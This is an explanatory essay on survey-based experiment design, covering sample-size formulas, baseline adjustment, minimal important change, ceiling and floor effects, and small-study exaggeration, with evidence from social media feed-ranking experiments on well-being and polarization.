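In an experiment, the team compares the average score of users on a new version with that of users on the old one. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is SD × √(2/n), which shrinks as the groups grow.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would miss the mark half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. Researchers therefore add another 0.84 standard errors, which raises the chance of a significant result, called the power, to 80%. The smallest effect that the experiment can reliably find is then 2.8 standard errors:

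minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

Writing the effect as a fraction of the SD, d, and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

For an effect of 0.05 SD, n is 15.7/0.0025, or about 6,280. *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) recommends memorising the formula with 16 in place of 15.7, which gives 6,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

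The team can do better by using what it knew about people before the experiment. Suppose the group with the new version happens to start out 0.2 points more satisfied than the other group. With a correlation of 0.80 between the first and second scores, the team would expect 0.16 points of that lead to remain at the end even if the new version did nothing. Analysis of covariance subtracts this expected lead from the result. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show how much this saves. Among people with the same starting score, the variance of the second score is only (1 − r²) of the original, and the required number of people shrinks in proportion:

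n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

At r = 0.80 the factor is 0.36, and 6,280 people become about 2,260.

| True effect | In points | No baseline survey | Baseline, r = 0.50 | Baseline, r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | 3.25 | 63 per group | 47 | 23 |
| 0.20 SD | 1.30 | 392 | 294 | 141 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.65 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 565 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.33 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.13 | 39,200 | 29,400 | 14,100 |

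A simpler method is to subtract each person's first score from their second and compare the average changes. Borm and colleagues show that this multiplies the number of people needed by (2 − 2r). At r = 0.80 the factor is 0.40, nearly as good as analysis of covariance. But the change in score also includes the noise in the first score, and below r = 0.50 the factor exceeds 1, so the team would need fewer people if it ignored the first survey.

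Online platforms call baseline adjustment CUPED (controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data). *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) cites a test in which adjusting for each user's number of searches in the week before the experiment removed more than 45% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 with the outcome. A platform already has such records for everyone, whereas getting a baseline for a survey scale takes an extra survey. The team can also combine several baseline variables, such as age, earlier satisfaction and past usage, but Borm and colleagues warn that it must choose them before seeing the results.

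A correlation of 0.80 may be optimistic for a trial. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports 464 correlations between baseline and follow-up questionnaire scores from 20 health trials. They averaged 0.50 and fell slightly with later follow-up. At 0.50 the team would need 4,710 people per group, about twice as many as it had planned. These figures include only people who complete both surveys, and in Leipzig only about half of those who filled in the scale at the start did so again six years later.

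Health researchers sometimes adapt the formula for individuals to groups by dividing the minimal detectable change by the square root of the number of people, as in *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate*. For 2,260 people this gives 0.17 points, about half the minimum detectable effect of an experiment with 2,260 people in each group. The 0.17 figure describes measurement error in one group's average change. It doesn't account for a comparison group or statistical power, so a team that used it to plan an experiment would recruit too few people.

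### Why a stable scale needs fewer people

Baseline adjustment removes more noise from a stable scale than from a changeable one, and the formulas show how much this is worth.

Compare the life satisfaction scale, with a correlation of 0.80, with a mood scale whose scores correlate at only 0.40 between surveys. If both move by 0.05 SD, the mood scale needs 0.84 × 6,280, or about 5,280 people per group, against 2,260. But mood should be easier to move. Writing L for life satisfaction and M for mood, the two requirements are:

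n(L) = 15.7 × (1 − r(L)²) ÷ d(L)²

n(M) = 15.7 × (1 − r(M)²) ÷ d(M)²

The mood scale needs fewer people when n(M) is less than n(L), and rearranging gives:

d(M) ÷ d(L) > √[(1 − r(M)²) ÷ (1 − r(L)²)] = √(0.84 ÷ 0.36) = 1.53

The life satisfaction scale needs fewer people than the mood measure unless the new version changes mood by more than about 1.5 times as much as life satisfaction, in SD units. If life satisfaction rises by 0.05 SD, mood has to rise by at least 0.076 SD for the mood measure to need fewer people.

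That threshold is not high. In the earlier illustration, the effect halved at each step between an action and a survey answer, so mood changed twice as much as lasting attitudes. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD on the mood scale would take about 1,320 people per group, while detecting 0.05 SD on the life satisfaction scale would take about 2,260. A scale's stability makes small effects easier to detect, but it can't make up for an effect that has mostly faded before it reaches the scale.

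The team can also reduce the noise in a mood scale by surveying people more often. Suppose it takes four readings on separate days before the launch and four after, any two readings correlate at 0.40, and the new version raises every later reading by 0.05 SD. Averaging the readings before and after the launch cuts the required sample from 5,280 people per group to about 1,630. Each person then completes eight surveys instead of two, which makes about 13,000 completed surveys per group, compared with 4,500 for the life satisfaction scale.

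### Detectable change and important change

Neither calculation shows whether a change is worth having. Health researchers estimate the minimal important change by asking people a question after the second survey, such as "How much has your mood changed since last time?", with answers from "much worse" to "much better". They then look at the scores of people who chose "a little better". They call this question an anchor, which is different from an anchor for an AI objective.

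Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, tried this with 775 people who rated their positive and negative feelings on a five-point scale, mostly two days apart and in some cases five. Those who said they felt "the same" had actually dropped by 0.18 points on positive feelings, perhaps because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer. The study therefore measured everyone else against this group:

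| Answer to the question about change | Difference in score from "the same" |
|---|---|
| A little more positive | +0.26 |
| A little less positive | −0.39 |
| A little more negative | +0.33 |
| A little less negative | −0.21 |

These differences are roughly a third to a half of an SD. It took a larger shift for people to report feeling worse than to report feeling better.

The method relies on people remembering how they felt before, and they may not. If they compared their earlier feelings with their current ones, their answers about change should correlate negatively with the first score and positively with the second, about equally strongly. For positive feelings, the correlation was 0.37 with the second score and almost zero with the first, so people seem to have answered largely from how they felt when asked.

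The estimated threshold also depends on the statistic used. Most studies take the average change among people who say they feel "a little better". Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Minimal important change (MIC)* that this average is above the threshold, because everyone in the group has already crossed it. But if people answer inaccurately when asked whether they feel better, the average comes out too low. Terwee and colleagues prefer a statistical model that finds the change in score at which a person becomes more likely to belong to the improved group than before the change was known. The result is still an average of personal thresholds, so it will be wrong for some people.

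The threshold for an important change depends on how "important" is defined. De Vet and colleagues describe one set of studies that counted people who felt slightly better and found thresholds of about one SEM. Another set required a good deal of improvement and found thresholds of 2.3 to 2.6 SEMs. De Vet and colleagues also cite evidence that the threshold depends on people's starting scores.

Many researchers avoid the problem by using half an SD, because a review of 38 studies found that most estimates fell close to it. De Vet and colleagues reply that half an SD is about the smallest difference people can perceive, so it doesn't show how large a difference must be for people to value it. Researchers have few alternatives for life satisfaction. SCIRE Project's *Clinician Summary SWLS v.8.1* (2022), a guide to the scale for clinicians who treat spinal cord injuries, states that nobody has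 established a minimal important difference for patients with these injuries.

If half an SD is roughly right, an important change in life satisfaction is about 3.3 points, well under the 8.1 points needed to detect a change in one person. A user could therefore make a gain they value without the team being able to confirm it from their score. If the team instead counts the users whose scores rise by at least 3.3 points, it would have to compare their share with the share in a control group, because noise alone would raise the scores of about a fifth of unchanged users by that much.

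### Small shifts and a billion users

The half-SD threshold describes changes within one person, so an average effect of 0.05 SD can still matter even though it is only a tenth of that threshold. An average rise of a third of a point could mean that a tenth of users gained 3.3 points each and the rest gained nothing. If the product had a billion users, 100 million people would experience a change they might well consider important.

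The same average could also come from everyone gaining a third of a point. Nobody would notice a gain that small, but fewer people would be in serious difficulty. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the lowest-scoring 5% of users are 50 million people. A uniform gain of 0.05 SD would leave about 4.5% below the old cut-off, or 5 million fewer people. An equal loss would add slightly more than 5 million.

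The importance of such a shift depends on how long it lasts and what resources it takes to produce. Anvari and Lakens note that applied researchers often set the smallest worthwhile effect by comparing benefits with costs. By that standard, a gain of 0.05 SD could justify a ranking change that takes almost no resources, but not three months of daily coaching.

Naming the smallest effect worth having also makes a null result informative. With 2,260 people per group and r = 0.80, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.035 SD either side of the estimate. If the estimate is zero, the team can rule out a benefit of 0.05 SD. With 100 people per group and the same correlation, the interval would extend 0.17 SD either side, so an estimate of zero would not rule out that benefit.

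### Why small studies exaggerate

When a small experiment does find a significant effect, it tends to overestimate its size. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 SD and the team tests 500 people per group without a baseline survey. The standard error is 0.063 SD, so an estimate has to reach 0.124 SD to be significant, which is two and a half times the true effect. The experiment has a 12% chance of a significant result, and the significant estimates would average about 0.155 SD, three times the true effect.

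*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 in a study with 80% power but grows quickly once power drops below 50%. Below about 10%, significant results often have the wrong sign as well. One example in the paper is a survey of 2,972 people which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl. Earlier research on births suggested that any real difference would be well under one point. The sample was large for psychology but far too small to detect a difference of that size. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be eight times too large on average.

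Medical trials have the same problem. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect the true effect of its treatment. A significant result from such a trial would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Across all the trials, a result that was only just significant typically overstated the effect by a factor of 1.7. Most trials have enough patients to detect the effect that doctors hope for, but many treatments turn out to do less, so van Zwet and colleagues do not blame careless planning.

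An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. If the chatbot team believed its estimate of 0.155 SD, it would plan a follow-up with about 650 people per group, which would have only a 15% chance of detecting the true effect of 0.05 SD. The team would probably miss the effect, and might conclude that the benefit had faded or that the scale didn't respond. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same problem in drug research, where an inflated first result leads to a confirmatory trial that is far too small.

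Companies that run many launch tests are especially likely to overestimate effects, because they tend to keep the features with significant gains. The sum of those gains will usually exceed the effect measured in a later holdout. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that stricter thresholds, which a team may set to avoid false alarms when testing many scales at once, lower power and so increase the exaggeration.

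Van Zwet and colleagues propose shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount learned from the whole collection of trials. They admit that some statisticians will object to treating a new trial as typical of such a varied collection. This objection is weaker when a platform shrinks its results using its own past launch tests, which resemble each other much more than medical trials do.

### Which calculation to use

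The table applies the formulas to life satisfaction, with an SD of 6.5 points. Calculations for a holdout should assume a lower correlation between surveys than those for a launch test, because more time passes between the surveys. The one-year correlation of 0.73 is a reasonable guide. If the holdout is much smaller than its comparison group, it needs only about half as many people as the table shows, because the larger group's average has almost no sampling error. The formulas don't apply to a company-wide goal because it has no comparison group.

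| Use of the scale | Calculation | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one user | Minimal detectable change: 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r) | 0.80 | 8.1 points |
| Launch test of 1–2 weeks | People per group: 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d² | 0.80 | 2,260 to find 0.33 points |
| Holdout of 6–12 months | People per group: 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d² | 0.73 | 2,930 to find 0.33 points |

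## Checking that scores have room to move

The sample sizes in the last section are based on the assumption that scores fully reflect changes in how people feel. That assumption fails when many people already give the highest answer. A user who strongly agrees with all five statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale scores 35, and will still score 35 if their life gets better. Researchers call this loss of information a ceiling effect, or a floor effect when many people score at the bottom of a scale.

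### How a ceiling hides a change

Suppose the chatbot team asks users one yes-or-no question, whether they felt supported this week. A common model treats the answer as a cut through an underlying feeling. The feeling varies smoothly between people, with an average of 0 and an SD of 1, and everyone above a threshold c answers yes. If a new version of the chatbot raises everyone's feeling by d, then:

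share answering yes = Φ(d − c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A question with more answer options has more thresholds but works the same way.

Suppose the new version raises the feeling by 0.2 SD. If half of users answered yes before, c is 0 and the share answering yes rises 7.9 points, from 50% to 57.9%. If 95% answered yes before, c is −1.645 and the share rises only 1.7 points, to 96.7%, even though the feeling improved by the same amount.

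Answers also vary less near the ceiling, which makes up for part of the loss. The SD of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.50 when half say yes and 0.22 when 95% do. Dividing each rise by its SD gives standardized effects of 0.159 and 0.080. The effect near the ceiling is about half as large, so the experiment needs about four times as many people to detect it.

| Already answer yes | Rise if feeling improves by 0.2 SD | Fall if feeling worsens by 0.2 SD | Standardized effect of the rise | People per group to detect the rise |
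|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9 points | 7.9 points | 0.159 | 625 |
| 80% | 5.1 | 6.1 | 0.128 | 960 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.080 | 2,440 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.043 | 8,600 |

If the team could measure the feeling directly, 392 people per group would be enough. A statistician can recover the 0.2 SD shift from any row by fitting the threshold model to the answers, but this doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

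### Room in one direction

Near a ceiling, a decline changes scores more than an equal improvement does, and the difference grows with the size of the shift. If 95% of users answer yes, an improvement of 0.5 SD raises that share by 3.4 percentage points, while an equal decline lowers it by 7.6. A scale like this may detect harm from a new feature but miss a benefit of the same size.

Scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale have more room to fall than to rise. The Leipzig average of 27 is 8 points (1.5 SD) below the top of the scale and 22 points (4.2 SD) above the bottom. Many health questionnaires are even more lopsided. McHorney and Tarlov (1995), in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, compared five of them. On one, a set of nine charts, 12–66% of chronically ill patients had the best possible score, depending on the chart, while only 1–6% had the worst. McHorney and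 Tarlov attributed this to the questionnaires defining health as an absence of limitations. A person who climbs stairs without difficulty gets the top score, whether or not they could run a marathon.

Some parts of a questionnaire can leave much more room for scores to improve than others. *The Swedish RAND-36* reports that, in a general-population health survey, 64.2% of people had the best possible score for emotional role functioning, meaning that emotional problems did not interfere with their daily activities. Only 3.5% had the best possible score for energy. If a product improved both, the change would be much more likely to show in the energy scores.

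### The 15 percent rule

Health researchers usually check for floor and ceiling effects with a rule of thumb. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (Terwee et al., 2007) counts an effect as present if more than 15% of people have the lowest or highest possible score. McHorney and Tarlov had already used the same cutoff for questionnaires that doctors would use to monitor individual patients. The cutoff is a convention. The threshold model gives no reason to choose 15%, and some researchers prefer 10%.

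A scale can pass the rule and still leave scores too little room to move. In *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, Comuth, Lauridsen and colleagues (2018) asked 232 heart patients how satisfied they were with their anti-clotting drug. Only 10.3% had the top score of 75, so the scale passed. But the smallest detectable change for one patient was 5.9 points, and 43.1% of patients scored too close to the top to improve by that much. Comuth and colleagues therefore prefer to count everyone whose score is within the smallest detectable change of either end of the scale.

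The Satisfaction With Life Scale would do badly on this stricter test, because roughly half of a population like Leipzig's already scores too high to gain the nine points needed. The test is too strict for experiments, though, because a group's average can rise when people gain only one or two points each.

A total score can also hide floors in single questions. In *Validation and application of the Dermatology Life Quality Index score*, psoriasis patients answered ten questions about how their skin affected their lives. On one question, 44% chose the lowest answer, but only 0.5% had the lowest possible total. If a treatment mainly affects what that question measures, the total will seem to have plenty of room to move even though that question has little.

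Sometimes many people score at the end of a scale because that score describes them accurately. *Calibrating ADL-IADL scales to improve measurement accuracy*, a review of questionnaires about everyday tasks such as washing and dressing, reports that 20% of people aged 95 and over need no help with these tasks. A disability scale that didn't place them at its limit would be wrong. Similarly, if most of a chatbot's users are not lonely, many will score at the floor of a loneliness scale, and a better scale would not change how much loneliness the chatbot could relieve.

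The share of people who score at a scale's limit depends on who answers. *The Childbirth Experience Questionnaire (CEQ)* notes that floors and ceilings often appear when researchers use an existing scale with a new population. The team should therefore check for both among its own users, including within subgroups, as *Implications for post critical illness trial design* does for sepsis survivors who recover along different paths.

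Subgroups matter because an average can hide a large change among the people whose scores had room to move. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube altered its recommender to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. Users who never saw such content could not benefit from this change.

### Is there a floor under support for violence?

Support for partisan violence could easily hit a floor, because someone who already rejects violence completely cannot score any lower. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking social media feeds. Together, they lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD but had no significant effect on support for violence. A floor might explain the difference.

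Participants answered two questions about violence on scales from 0 to 100. One asked when it is acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, with 0 meaning never. The other asked how far violence is justified in advancing political goals. The paper's supplement gives two versions of the second question, one about violence by the participant's own party and one about violence by the other party. People may well judge these differently, so the wording could affect how many answer 0.

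The obvious check is the share of people who answered 0 at the start, but the supplement reports neither that share nor the average score. It does report the party thermometer gap, which is how much more warmly people rate their own party than the other one. The gap averaged 40 points (SD 35) on a scale from −100 to 100, so it had ample room to move in both directions.

The published results still limit how large an effect a floor could have hidden. Support for violence rose by an estimated 0.020 SD (standard error 0.018), so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.015 SD to a rise of 0.055 SD. A floor does little to hide a rise, so it could only have hidden a fall. If 95% of participants answered 0, slightly less than half of a small shift in attitude would reach the score in the threshold model, and the interval would allow a true fall of up to about 0.03 SD. If 99% answered 0,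 it would allow about 0.06 SD. The model is simpler than the real scale, which also records differences above 0, but it suggests that a floor could have hidden a fall about the size of the one in polarization, or perhaps twice that, but hardly a large one.

The null result could also reflect low statistical power rather than a floor. With a standard error of 0.018, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.018, or 0.05 SD. If support for violence had fallen by as much as polarization did, the experiment would have missed it about two times in three, even on a scale with unlimited room. Or the new rankings may have had no effect on support for violence. Analyzing the people who started above 0 would help to separate these explanations. Stray and colleagues split the effect by party, race and gender, and found no significant differences for violence, but they did not split it by starting score.

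### Where a question is informative

To find out where on a scale the room runs out, researchers use item response theory, which gives every question its own position on the underlying feeling. For a yes-or-no question, a standard version of the model is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a person says yes, and θ is the person's level of the feeling in SDs. The difficulty b is the level at which half of people say yes, and a describes how sharply answers switch from no to yes around that level. The information in the answer is:

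information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P is 0.5, because the answer is then hardest to guess in advance. If a is 2, the question provides 1 unit of information about a person whose level is exactly b. For someone 2 SD higher, P is 0.98 and the information drops to 0.07, so it would take 14 such questions to provide as much information as one whose b matches that person's level. The standard error of a person's estimated level is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Adding up the information from all the questions at each level of θ therefore shows where a scale is precise and where it can barely tell people apart.

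An adaptive test uses these curves to choose questions. It starts with a question of medium difficulty and estimates the person's level from the answer. Then it selects the question from a large bank that gives the most information at that level, updates the estimate, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. Very satisfied users get harder questions than dissatisfied ones, but all scores are on the same scale because researchers have already estimated a and b for every question in the bank.

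PROMIS, an American system of health questionnaires, has question banks of this kind. *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)* compared a summary score based on PROMIS with the EQ-5D, a short and widely used health questionnaire, in the same patients. On depression, 16% of patients were near the best end of the PROMIS measure, against 33% for the EQ-5D. But on the summary scores, which combine separate areas of health into one number, 42% of patients were near the bottom of the PROMIS-based score, while 31% were near the top of the EQ-5D. Even with well-chosen questions, many patients can score near one end of the total, depending on how it weights the questions.

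### Making room, and what it costs

Content platforms often run into ceiling effects because users rarely answer below 4 on five-point questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube addressed this with a survey whose options were "not good," "good," "very good," "extremely good," and "absolutely outstanding." Four of the five are favorable, so people who would all have chosen the top answer on an ordinary scale can give different answers.

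Suppose 80% of users answer 5 on the old question, 15% answer 4 and 5% answer 3. Under the threshold model, detecting an improvement of 0.2 SD in the underlying feeling would take about 960 people per group, the same as if the platform had recorded only whether people chose the top answer. If the new options divided users into five equal groups, it would take about 450.

However, a 4 on the new question means something different from a 4 on the old one, so the platform can no longer compare its results with earlier years or with other companies' surveys. The new options also create a floor, because a viewer who found a video dull and one who found it upsetting both have to choose "not good". This makes the question a poor way to look for harm.

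Adding harder questions raises the ceiling of a scale without changing its existing wording. For life satisfaction, these would be statements that only very satisfied people agree with. But the new total has no published norms, and a score on eight statements cannot be compared with the Leipzig average of 27.0 on the original five. The team could ask the original five statements first and score them separately, though the survey would be longer. It could also run a calibration study, in which the same people answer the old and new statements, and use item response theory to place both on one scale.

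Finer answer scales help people who fall between two options. *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Young Disability Questionnaire-Spine into Turkish*, a 2026 study of children with back and neck pain, found that 23.1% gave the lowest answer on a single sleep question scored from 0 to 4. On the two scores that combined several questions and ran from 0 to 100, the figures were 1.5% and 0.5%. But more options do not help someone whose honest answer is "never", as with the violence questions. They also prevent comparison with existing norms, even if the old scores are multiplied by a constant, because people do not use a 100-point slider as if it were a stretched seven-point scale.

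The team can keep the original scale, and still compare each user's score with the norms, if it surveys only people who start well away from the limit. The average effect then applies to those people and is weak evidence about everyone else. Selecting people for their low scores also produces some apparent improvement, because part of what lowered their scores was temporary. If the overall average is 27 and scores correlate at 0.80 between surveys, a group selected with an average of 17 will average about 19 the next time even if nothing has changed. The team therefore has to select users first, then randomly assign them to the new or old version and compare the two groups at the end.

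## What changes to social media feeds have moved

Researchers have run several randomised experiments comparing social media feeds, and asked the same users questions ranging from what they saw last week to how they feel about their lives. If a system's actions affect lasting attitudes less than immediate experience, answers to narrow questions about recent experience should change more than answers to broad ones.

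Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants believe, based on their experience, that changes to feed ranking often shift what people report experiencing but typically move well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The public evidence for this view comes largely from leaked documents of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### What the platforms' own tests found

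Some survey answers depend almost directly on what the feed shows. If a platform lowers the ranking of posts that its software classifies as nudity, fewer people will say they have seen nudity. Answers to questions about individual posts also change. In 2022 Facebook began using small negative signals, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and the measure of whether posts help people understand political issues by 3.9%.

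Satisfaction with the whole platform was harder to shift. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", a large change that favoured posts likely to start exchanges between people. The number of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Results on other measures of satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant, even in large samples. An internal document from 2020 described measures of sentiment towards the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

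Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about the 2018 change and compared them with a holdout group that had kept the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. The minimum detectable effect depends on the size of the holdout group, which Cunningham and colleagues do not give. With no baseline survey, it would be 0.018 SD if the two groups were equal and 0.04 SD if only 5% of the people surveyed were in the holdout group. In either case, Facebook would probably have noticed an effect of 0.05 SD.

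Instagram's test of hidden likes is the clearest example of a change that affected a narrow measure but not a broad one. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

But a percentage can make a small effect look bigger than it is. Suppose 40% of users had reported negative comparison. A relative fall of 2% would bring that down to 39.2%, a shift of 0.016 SD, and a fall of two percentage points would be 0.04 SD. Both are below the 0.05 SD that the workshop gave as the usual limit for broad outcomes. Instagram may have detected the change in social comparison mainly because it could survey so many people, and an equally small change in well-being would be no easier to detect.

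Cunningham and colleagues warn that the null results don't prove platforms have no effect on well-being or polarization. Many publishers say that ranking changes affect what they produce, and experiments that compare individual users miss this effect. One platform at the workshop reported that broad measures sometimes change. It recommended testing larger ranking changes and asking people about their last session, as a middle step between asking about single posts and asking about life in general.

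### Five new rankings and one set of questions

Experiments are hard to compare because each one changes the feed by a different amount. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge avoids this problem by asking the same people about many things. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit, who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The extension ran for about six months around the 2024 presidential election, from September to February. It sent the control group's feeds through the same server and returned them unchanged, with the same delay, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

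The team chose three of the five ranking algorithms, or rankers, through a competition among researchers and added two based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It had planned to pool the results from all five, which gives the most precise estimates. The table shows the pooled results, converted to 95% confidence intervals in SDs.

| Measure | What it asks about | Effect | 95% interval |
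|---|---|---|---|
| Experience index | Good and bad experiences on each platform in the past two weeks | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| WHO-5 well-being | Mood and energy in the past two weeks | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| News knowledge | Which of five recent headlines are true | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Affective polarization | Warmth towards, and comfort with friends from, each party | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
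| Empathy | Seeing things from the other party's point of view | 0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Social trust | Whether most people can be trusted | 0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |

The largest estimate was for social trust, one of the broadest questions. Trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, a bigger change in SD units than the change in the experience index. Its interval is wide, so we can't conclude from the data that trust moved more than the other measures. Still, nothing in the table suggests that people's reports of recent experiences were much more responsive than their attitudes. The experience index moved only 1.4 times as far as the polarization index, and both had a standard error of 0.012.

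WHO-5 hardly changed, although it covers the past two weeks, as the experience index does. Its questions are broader than the experience questions, which are about a named platform. WHO-5 covers whether people woke up rested and found their days interesting, which depend on a great deal besides their feeds. The interval rules out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 SD from these rankers.

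Polarization, measured as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, fell by 1.5 points out of 100, or 0.04 SD. On its own, this was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare it with the long-term rise in American polarization of about 0.6 points a year, so the rankers undid around two and a half years of that rise. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The estimates for the two halves are too imprecise to be significant separately, but the index improves when people come to like their own party less, which matters to a designer who uses it as an anchor.

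The experience index combines four questions about each platform: whether people had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, came across something that affected them negatively, or saw content that was bad for the world. Scores got worse, mostly because of two rankers. An asterisk in the next table marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Polarization | Experience | Trust |
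|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that show, for example, curiosity, compassion or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.097* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.041 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | 0.068 |
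| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.078 |

Add News ranked best on polarization but worst on users' experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that users' experience suffered because news is often unpleasant, people dislike seeing their preconceptions contradicted, and the inserted posts came from accounts users had not chosen to follow. A narrow measure that responds quickly can therefore point in the opposite direction from the attitude a designer cares about. Add News also failed to raise news knowledge, the outcome it was designed to improve (estimate −0.089 SD, standard error 0.066). The quiz was short, with five headlines per survey, but a benefit of more than 0.04 SD is unlikely.

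The rankers' effects may be larger than these figures suggest, because the extension worked only in desktop browsers. Participants actively used the three platforms there for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, and still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. An earlier review of attempts to reduce polarization, which Stray and colleagues cite, found an average shift of 5.4 points on the thermometer scale, mostly from single sessions. Scores can evidently shift by more than 1.5 points when people receive a concentrated intervention, though according to the review, there are serious doubts about how long such effects last.

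People had also used the new feeds for less than the stated six months when they answered. The rankers started between 6 September and 21 October, and the last survey ended on 20 January, so people had used them for at most four and a half months. The analysis pools this survey with one from the week before the election, which had more responses (5,700 against 3,739). By then, three of the five rankers had been running for a month or less. Stray and colleagues think they captured the rankers' lasting effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That is plausible for the last survey, but the estimates average its answers with those from before the election.

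### Asking inside the feed

If effects fade before a later survey, researchers might do better to ask people while they scroll. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment on X that did this with good results. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. These made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

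The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds for seven days. That group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted extra flagged posts, and exposure to them rose by 23%. Short questions, made to look like coloured posts, appeared in the feed throughout. All participants also completed a longer survey before and after the experiment.

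| Question | When asked | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | In the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | After the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger (0–100) | In the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness (0–100) | In the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Anger and sadness (5-point frequency) | After the experiment | Not significant | Not significant |

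The results for anger and sadness fit the idea that momentary feelings respond first and have little lasting effect. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But the questions differed in wording as well as timing. In the feed, people moved a slider to show how angry they felt. Afterwards, they recalled how often they had felt angry on social media over the past week and chose one of five answers. The later question may have missed a lasting effect because it was coarser and relied on memory.

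Warmth is the better test, because people rated it from 0 to 100 both in the feed and in the later survey. The two effects were almost identical in the group that saw more hostile posts. In the other group the in-feed effect was larger, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The in-feed questions weren't clearly more precise either, even though participants answered about a dozen of them and completed the later survey only once. People's opinion of the other party seems to have shifted within a week and remained so the next day, when the experiment last measured it. Both later results were barely significant, so they probably overstate the true effect somewhat.

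The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also placed questions in the feed, once a week, and found no effect on people's answers. The questions covered warmth towards the other party, interest in politics, expected political violence, how hard it is to see the other side's view, and whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted. Stray and colleagues say the low response rate may be why. They received 2,721 answers to the warmth question over the whole study, while Piccardi and colleagues collected roughly 16,000 in ten days from far fewer people.

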